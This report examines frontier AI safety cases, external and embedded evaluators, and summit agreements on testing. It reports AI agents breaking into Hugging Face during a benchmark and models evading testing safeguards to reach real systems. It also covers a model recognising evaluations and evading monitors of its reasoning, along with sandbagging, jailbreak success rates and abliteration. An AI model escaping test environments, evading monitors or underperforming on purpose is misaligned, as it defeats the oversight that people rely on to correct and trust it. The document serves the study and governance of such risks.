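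The argument moves from a general claim to specific test results:

1. **Risk models.** The developer lists ways in which the model could lead to harm, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. For example, the model might help someone without technical expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. **Proxy tasks.** Nobody can test the model on real infrastructure, so the developer chooses tasks that require similar skills. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The developer also needs to know how well people of different skill levels do on these tasks.
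3. **Settings.** A non-expert might chat with the model, or an attacker might build an agent around it. The developer tests each setting that matters for the risk model.
4. **Results.** The argument succeeds if, in every setting, a non-expert with the model still performs below the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

The template starts with the easiest route to harm. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the model can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level, it is unlikely to pose a serious danger elsewhere. Starting there saves a great deal of testing, but the reasoning may not always hold. An expert may get more from a model than a novice, because the expert notices its mistakes and knows what to ask for.

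Goemans and colleagues also want developers to list "defeaters", reasons why the argument might fail. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. A foreign state may have better training data than the testers and so get better performance from the model. The template relies on monitoring after release, and on withdrawing the model if necessary, to deal with entirely new kinds of attack that nobody can test for in advance. Withdrawal would not work for an open-weight model, and commercial pressure might discourage a company from withdrawing any model.

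The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that assigning probabilities might be better. This would matter because if an argument depends on ten independent claims, and the developer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

### When the model can do it

The inability argument was reasonable when the best models failed most apprentice-level tasks, but it no longer works for models that can take over Zero Energy. Developers can still make narrower claims of inability. For instance, Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 solved none of Irregular's 15 hardest challenges. But that result can't support the claim that the model poses no serious cyber risk, because most organisations are easier targets.

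Goemans and colleagues mention two arguments a developer could make instead. A control argument is that the model can't do harm with its safeguards in place. A trustworthiness argument is that it could do harm but consistently won't. OpenAI uses both in its case for releasing Astra. It relies on safeguards to stop malicious users, and on alignment training, backed up by monitoring, to stop the model from acting harmfully by itself.

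As evidence for control, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but 8.5% of requests still got past the refusals. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who gets past a refusal still faces filters and a possible ban. But new jailbreaks keep appearing, as AISI's safeguard tests have shown.

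To test trustworthiness, OpenAI built decoys into the hardest tasks of ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents had been working on when they broke into Hugging Face. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while GPT-6.2 Astra never did. This is encouraging if Astra behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that developers can rely on this. He points to OpenAI's findings that Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. He thinks monitoring a model's reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most.

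An argument based on safeguards therefore has to be rechecked more often than one based on inability. A weak model remains weak even if someone steals it or gets past its refusals, at least until better elicitation or further training improves it. The safety of a strong model depends on its current protections, which can get worse from one version to the next. In early tests, for example, GPT-6.2 was less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra had been.

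On a set of browser flaws from June to August, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had earlier reported 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra on what seems to be the same set, so the test conditions may have changed. OpenAI responded to the increase in capability by tightening the default limits, which made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

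It is also unclear how good safeguards need to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 version for this, and the Astra decision did not resolve it. The framework's phrase "sufficiently minimize" could mean that a determined criminal would need either a day or a year to get past the safeguards.

### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how much these frameworks commit companies to do. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework did not mention the subject, to 100%, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

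| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median. Comparing AI companies with the nuclear industry may be too demanding for such a young field, but it is harder to object to comparing them with their competitors.

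No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed, and plans for preventing loss of control were mostly research directions. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Goemans and colleagues think nobody can yet evaluate numerical risk limits reliably, which would partly excuse the low scores on risk tolerance. But Stelling and colleagues also accepted descriptions in words, such as a scenario the company would not tolerate, and most frameworks lacked clear descriptions.

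Independent checks were weak too. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audits. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it has since started to let outside assessors work inside the company.

The grades cover only companies' written frameworks, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly, while one that broke detailed promises could score well. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing the test results that its framework had promised. The grades also involve judgement, so the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means little. G42's third place calls for caution too, because SaferAI had helped write the Emirati company's framework. Still, the central criticism, that outsiders often can't tell from a framework what a company would do or whether it has kept its word,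 does not depend on exact scores.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's top score was for the May 2025 version of its policy. In February 2026, the company adopted a version that dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

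The case for this condition is that a pause by one company achieves little if others carry on. The company would lose customers and influence, and the most advanced models would come from competitors who might be less careful. This argument is serious, especially when several companies have models of similar ability. But the condition also means that the pledge no longer applies when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

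Stelling and colleagues had already criticised frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, because they could let standards weaken across the industry. If every leading company promised to pause only if it had a clear lead, none would have to pause in a close race, however dangerous their models became. A company could avoid this by promising to pause if its main competitors paused too, but each would need a way to check that the others had paused.

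Later events suggest that companies have more room to slow down than the argument implies. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, while competing closely with Anthropic. But these delays were short, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale within two months, so they don't show that a company would stop for a year if its safeguards required it.

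## Who tests the models, and how independent are they?

The developer's own staff produce most of the test results used in release decisions. Outsiders can check those results or run their own tests, but the developer usually chooses the testers and decides what they may see.

### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | What it usually sees | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
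| Developers' own teams | Everything, throughout development | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Government institutes, such as AISI | A model shortly before release, often without safeguards | Taxpayers | The institute | The institute, except for what it has agreed to keep confidential |
| Non-profits, such as METR | Anything from a finished model to internal records | Donors, while developers provide free use of models | The non-profit, within an agreed scope | The non-profit, though some need the developer's approval |
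| Commercial firms, such as Irregular | What the client provides | Clients, including developers | The firm and its client | Depends on the contract |

Developers' own teams know the models best, but they work for companies that want to sell those models. These teams normally publish their results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that system cards can contain little detail about how the team got its results.

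Government institutes have no commercial stake in a model's release. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free tokens. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can turn down a bad arrangement. A firm like Irregular has more reason to avoid upsetting a client. Its scores won't necessarily be lower as a result, because a developer that sells security products may welcome a high score.

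### What testers can conclude from each level of access

| Access | What testers can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | A customer can get the model to do something harmful | Whether the model has abilities that it refuses to use |
| A version without safeguards | The model can do a task or, after thorough elicitation, probably can't | Whether it failed on purpose, or would succeed after more training |
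| Raw reasoning, and the means to retrain the model or inspect its internal workings | A low score probably reflects a real lack of ability | How the company uses and protects the model |
| Training records, monitoring logs and staff | The company's own precautions work as it describes | Whatever the company did not record |

Researchers do not have full access even to the public product. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* points out that companies can restrict a researcher's account and block the requests that would reveal a problem. Researchers may also face legal claims for breaking the terms of service. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, records proposals for a "safe harbor" that would protect researchers.

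Removing a model's safeguards prevents refusals but not sandbagging. Raw reasoning can help evaluators detect sandbagging, although Astra's control over its written reasoning makes that reasoning less reliable evidence than it used to be. Chen and colleagues note that developers now give most outsiders only summaries of the reasoning. In early 2026, however, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

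Testers who can train the model themselves may uncover abilities that prompting does not. When METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4, it said it could not reliably judge the model's risks until it had tested the final version and done its own training on it (quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*). METR described this early work with developers as informal pilots.

Internal records support claims about the company as well as the model. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic provided five passages missing from its public risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could use these to check Anthropic's reasoning, but it still depended on documents and answers that Anthropic had prepared.

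### A few days before release

AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rely on developers to share unreleased models voluntarily. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required developers to have outsiders evaluate their models.

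Testers can have very little time with a model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, finishing four days before its release. The older GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days to solve Zero Energy, so four days would allow only two such runs in a row. Testers can do several runs at once, but they have little time to change the scaffold and try again.

Non-profit evaluators can also get too little time. According to NPR, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra and narrowed its assessment to fit, but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions evaluators work under, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another non-profit evaluator, says outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

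These limits matter most when a model does badly on a test, because four days are rarely enough to rule out a dangerous ability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also warn that limited access, information and time make evaluations less rigorous (*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026).

Testers keep some of what they learn confidential. AISI published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model's release, but its 2025 Trends Report described safeguard tests without naming the systems. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the METR researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer made it and when it is being tested, and they refer to it by a codename.

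### The proposal to put evaluators inside companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same.

There are reasons for this besides the lack of time before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. The risk also depends on the company's precautions, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and outsiders can't learn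 about these from the model alone. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident supports the conclusion.

METR has also tested companies' monitoring systems. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and METR later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's with help from Redwood Research. METR reports that both exercises found previously unknown weaknesses, which tests of a finished model would have missed.

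Six days after Amodei's essay, an industry group of evaluators published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They have no other significant business with the company, and no payment depends on what they find.
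- **Different viewpoints.** Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings, evidence and terms of access. The company may remove information only for narrow reasons and within a time limit.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators do not risk lawsuits or the loss of their funding if their findings are unflattering.
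- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to staff privately.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes more specific recommendations: continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. It also argues that embedding can be more secure than other kinds of deep access, which may explain some of the appeal of embedding to companies.

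### What has happened since

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a six-person METR team employee-like access, with company computers, office space and internal tools. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. These exclusions go further than the forum's conditions, which exempt only the data of customers and other third parties.

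Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators, including SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic can require redactions in the second and third tiers, and evaluators can publicly criticise those redactions as long as they don't reveal what was removed. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish.

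OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each assessor "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the assessment. METR, for example, will study bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities only within that run.

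Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or misquoted employees, but it also makes it harder to publish what a worried employee reveals in private.

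Mowshowitz is right that this is less than employee-like access, but it lets outsiders examine training records and unreleased models that an ordinary pre-release test would not cover.

### What companies keep back, and why

Evaluators with deep access to a company may be unable to publish all the evidence they see. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in a project that Anthropic arranged before its embedding scheme and kept separate from it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain what kinds of evidence were missing.

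Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up too. The second reason is good if faster progress is itself dangerous, but both reasons cover much the same information, so readers can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or Anthropic's lead.

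Companies also worry that outsiders will leak information or lose it to hackers. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May they tried to reach internal data through part of a system that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near-misses. If evaluators work on a company's own computers, less of its information has to leave the company's systems.

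Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep some test questions hidden, since a developer that knew them could train its model on them. Embedding evaluators in the company may make this harder, because an evaluator who runs tests on the company's machines has to trust the company not to look at the questions.

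### Goodwill and conflicts of interest

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Bank examiners, however, work for an authority with legal power over the bank, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this. Both companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes outside evaluation, but no court can enforce it.

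So far, dependence on Anthropic has not kept METR from criticising it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also found that the public risk report understated how much progress was accelerating. METR published the review in November, the month Anthropic planned to go public. This is reassuring, but METR is well known and well funded, and a smaller evaluator might find it harder to risk losing access.

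METR discloses that it has conflicts of interest. Developers give it access to unreleased models and free computing, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people involved in its evaluations have close personal relationships with company employees. METR has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, but such ties are hard to avoid. The field has only a few dozen organisations, and the people qualified to evaluate a frontier model have often worked with those who build them.

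Business ties are easier to avoid. In September, Anthropic announced an embedded partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which also helps Anthropic promote its products to businesses. If that work is significant, the arrangement breaks the forum's first condition. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. At OpenAI, Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it does less to inform outsiders.

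### Access and evidence

Even a fully independent evaluator may not learn much, an objection that Brookings, a Washington think tank, makes in the title of its article *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives strong reasons to take this objection seriously. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify, so an audit rests on the evaluator's judgement. If the basis for that judgement is secret, nobody can use it to develop good safety standards.

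Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Apollo is testing four such claims at OpenAI. One is that models have not tried to subvert the company's control during internal use.

One clear counterexample would disprove that claim, but confirming it is much harder. Suppose an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use, would recognise any attempt at subversion, and finds none. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that attempts occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 records (3 divided by the number of records read). If there were a million records in total, almost 1,000 could still contain attempts. Automated monitors can search all the records, but they may miss the best-hidden attempts.

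Cotra's objection applies less to dangerous capabilities than to loss of control. If a model takes over a test network, the result is fairly easy to interpret, and other testers can repeat the test with the same model and network. In capability tests, deep access is most useful when a model fails, because evaluators can check whether the developer elicited its full ability and whether the model was trying. Outsiders have fewer ways to check an evaluator's conclusions about a model's intentions or a company's pace of research, so redactions do more damage there.

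## What have governments and companies agreed at summits?

Outside evaluators depend largely on developers' voluntary cooperation, and since 2023 governments have used international summits to get developers to promise some of it publicly. The resulting texts are not treaties, and no court can enforce them. But several governments founded their testing institutes around the time of these summits, and many developers wrote their safety frameworks only after promising to do so at one.

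| Agreement | Who signed | Notable absentees | On testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Companies (only governments signed) | Developers have a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Most Chinese developers | Each company sets its own thresholds and tests against them |
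| Seoul Statement of Intent (May 2024) | 10 countries and the EU | China | Government institutes cooperate on the science of testing |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | 61 countries at first, including China and India | US, UK | No new promises on dangerous capabilities |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | None of the leading AI powers | Voluntary sharing of tools and benchmarks |
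| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 21 countries and the European Commission | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | Mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluation |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | 6 countries, 10 companies and 4 civil-society organisations | US, China, Google, Meta | A common framework, and independent evaluation "where appropriate" |

### Bletchley: agreeing that there is a risk

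The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and named cyber security and biotechnology as particular concerns. They also said that developers of such models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing and evaluating them. They did not specify any tests, thresholds or deadlines. The declaration's main achievement was that the United States and China both agreed to its description of the risks.

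On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China met leading developers. They supported a role for governments in testing new models before and after release. This went further than the declaration, but appeared only in an unsigned statement by the chair.

The summit also led to a regular review of the science, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated experts to advise on the first edition, which summarises evidence but does not recommend policies. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may choose measures that turn out to be unnecessary, while one that waits for strong evidence may be unprepared if a dangerous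 capability appears suddenly. The second edition warns that testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

The UN now has its own scientific panel, which released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

### Seoul: companies set their own limits

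At the next summit, in May 2024, companies made promises of their own. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Each company promised to:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it;
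- publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

This was a big step from Bletchley, because test results could now, at least in principle, stop a release. But each company sets its own thresholds. As the comparison of cyber thresholds showed, the same model can cross one company's threshold but not another's, so two companies could make opposite decisions about it while both keeping the promise. A company could also raise a threshold without breaking the promise.

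The commitments on outside testing were looser. Companies agreed to consider the results of independent evaluations "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing risks, so a company that involved none could comply by saying so.

Governments made two promises in Seoul. Ten countries and the EU signed one of them, the Statement of Intent, which led to the network of institutes now called NAAIMES. Since the Bletchley summit, the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore had founded institutes, and the EU had created an AI Office with a safety unit. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, pointed out at the time that experts did not agree on what "frontier" meant or what red-teaming an AI model involved. It thought the statement was valuable because it gave the institutes a way to share findings and develop common methods.

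In a separate statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on identifying thresholds for severe risk, aiming to have proposals by the French summit. China attended but did not sign. If governments had agreed on shared thresholds, companies would have lost much of their freedom to decide which capabilities were too dangerous.

### Paris and New Delhi: more signatures, less on testing

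The French summit in February 2025 had different priorities. Its organisers, France and India, wanted to highlight AI's effects on society and sustainability, according to the Norwegian Government's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris*. Signatories called for open, inclusive and ethical AI and warned against a concentrated market. The summit launched an observatory on AI's energy use but produced no shared thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

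Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reports that 61 countries, including China, initially signed the Paris summit's declaration, but the US and UK did not. US Vice President J.D. Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a booming industry. The British government, by contrast, complained that the declaration did not adequately address national security or give enough practical detail on global governance.

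At the New Delhi summit a year later, more than 80 countries, this time including the US and the UK, endorsed a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. It was built around voluntary projects, including a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. Leading companies separately promised to publish statistics on how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages. Such tests are useful, and models may well be easier to misuse in languages that developers have tested less, but the promise did not specifically cover dangerous capabilities.

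The number of signatures is a poor measure of progress because the most widely signed texts call for the least testing. Only 21 countries signed the call for mandatory tests. This is consistent with governments avoiding promises that might constrain their own companies.

### Evian and the September call

On 17 June 2026, political leaders met the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian, France. The meeting matters for testing mainly because of what followed. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the French presidency describes its November meeting, which produced the Paris Call, as a continuation of these contacts. The Paris Call also lists Evian among the meetings that laid the groundwork for cooperation.

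Between the two meetings, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic reported that its models had also reached real organisations' systems. On 21 September, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The call refers to AI systems that have evaded testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission. It first listed leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. By the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21 (Stanciuc, 2026).

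They called on:

- companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks;
- governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation;
- UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

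In the text, "mandatory" describes something companies should include in their own protocols. The leaders did not promise to pass laws requiring tests. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call neither specifies thresholds nor creates a testing regime, so governments would still have to negotiate both.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors the use of nuclear material, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material, and many states have accepted inspections by treaty. A model's capability cannot be measured as directly, and an inspector with a small budget could place a model below a threshold that it would cross in the hands of a well-funded attacker.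 States would have to agree on the test, how much effort goes into it and who runs it before crossing a threshold could trigger a meeting between them.

### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which covers testing in more detail than the other summit agreements. Macron's office presented it as the first declaration to combine companies' commitments with a coordinated international response, ABC Color reports. Sixteen companies had already made joint commitments in Seoul, but in a separate text from the governments', whereas in Paris companies and governments signed the same one.

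| Subject | What signatories promise | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framework | Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common one, with shared standards and tools | Yes, but there is no deadline |
| Public repository | They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | They can see what is there, but not what is missing |
| Independent evaluation | Developers will support it where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Barely, since a developer can say it was not appropriate |
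| Shutdown | Developers will have ways to stop models under their control, including during training and internal use | Only with access to the company |
| Incident alerts | They will share information and explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help | Partly, when an incident becomes public |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels for raising concerns | Yes |

The common framework is meant to focus on misuse, including cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risk that people lose control of a model. It would build on existing frameworks. Signatories expect NAAIMES to help make evaluation results comparable between countries. Results often can't be compared today because evaluators give models different budgets and count success differently. A standard format could fix much of this by requiring evaluators to state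 the number of attempts, the token budget and the scaffold.

Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, suggests that the repository could provide clearer information than the cryptic warnings companies issue about their own models. That depends on who decides what is "sensitive", which the signatories did not settle. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show how broadly a company may interpret the word. But the repository may also include red-teaming protocols and benchmarking tools, some of which would become less useful if developers could train models on them. It would be sensible to publish methods and results but keep private any questions that evaluators still use.

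The promise on independent evaluation is the weakest of the main ones. Developers agree to support it "where appropriate" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign without changing anything. Elsewhere, the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". That commitment is much firmer, but it applies only where an authority has set or recognised such standards.

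The wording was softer than in September, when governments asked for mandatory testing and "sufficient access". The governments had probably not changed their minds, since five of the six countries that signed in Paris, all except France, had also signed the September call. The wording was probably softer because companies now had to agree to it. Their agreement may have been worth the weaker text, since a modest promise by OpenAI and Anthropic could affect more models than a demanding request from governments that host few frontier developers.

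The shutdown promise covers training and internal use as well as released models, but the signatories do not say what should lead a company to use the shutdown mechanism. A company also can't stop a problem until it notices it, and OpenAI took days to detect the Hugging Face breach. The signatories call for real-time monitoring of emerging capabilities, though developers only "recognize" its importance.

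The words "within their control" exclude downloaded copies of open-weight models, which no developer can switch off. Signatories acknowledge the danger of abliteration (editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests), but they do not promise any particular measure against it. They also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight models for research and safety. Mistral AI publishes such models and Hugging Face hosts them, so fewer companies might have signed a stricter text.

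The signatories support aligning how they classify incidents and sharing early information on serious ones, between companies as well as between governments. They agreed only to explore whether a formal mechanism would help and what it might cover. Shared alerts could be more useful than this cautious wording suggests. With a working alert system, the first company to discover the error in Irregular's test environment could have warned the others.

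### Who signed in Paris, and who did not

The official list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains:

- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

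The signatory list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) differs, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaving out Sakana AI. Those three countries attended the meeting, so the Dutch government may have mistaken attendees for signatories. They could also have joined overnight, since the text remains open to new signatories, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November.

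The official copies differ in wording. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French president's office, both include verification among the areas that urgently need results, while Canada's copy leaves it out. The difference has no legal effect, but verification is the part of any testing agreement that matters most to people who doubt the companies.

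The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China had signed at Bletchley, at the 2025 Paris summit and in New Delhi, but joined neither of the autumn's more specific texts. The French presidency's list of participants also omits the EU. Because the EU sets common rules for its members in many areas, dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026) raises the question of whether Macron was bypassing it.

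The absences limit what the Paris Call can do. The US and China are home to most frontier developers, and several of the companies that signed do not compete at the frontier, such as Black Forest Labs, known for image generators, and Synthesia, known for video avatars. Google's absence matters especially for incident alerts because the company was slow to confirm the breach by its Gemini model. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and they developed the models with the strongest published results on AISI's cyber ranges.

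### Which promises were kept

The Paris Call is too recent to judge, but most of the earlier promises are not.

Governments set up the institutes and the network they announced. The *International AI Safety Report* has appeared before each summit since Bletchley. Governments also gained much of the testing role discussed at Bletchley. AISI and its American counterpart now test many leading models before release, though companies provide access voluntarily and often only briefly.

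Companies did less well on publishing a safety framework, the Seoul promise that is easiest to check. Of the 20 signatories, 12 published one, and some leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, already had one before Seoul. Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks, and none scored well. Still, outsiders can hold a company to even a weak framework. xAI, for example, promised test results but did not publish them for Grok 4.

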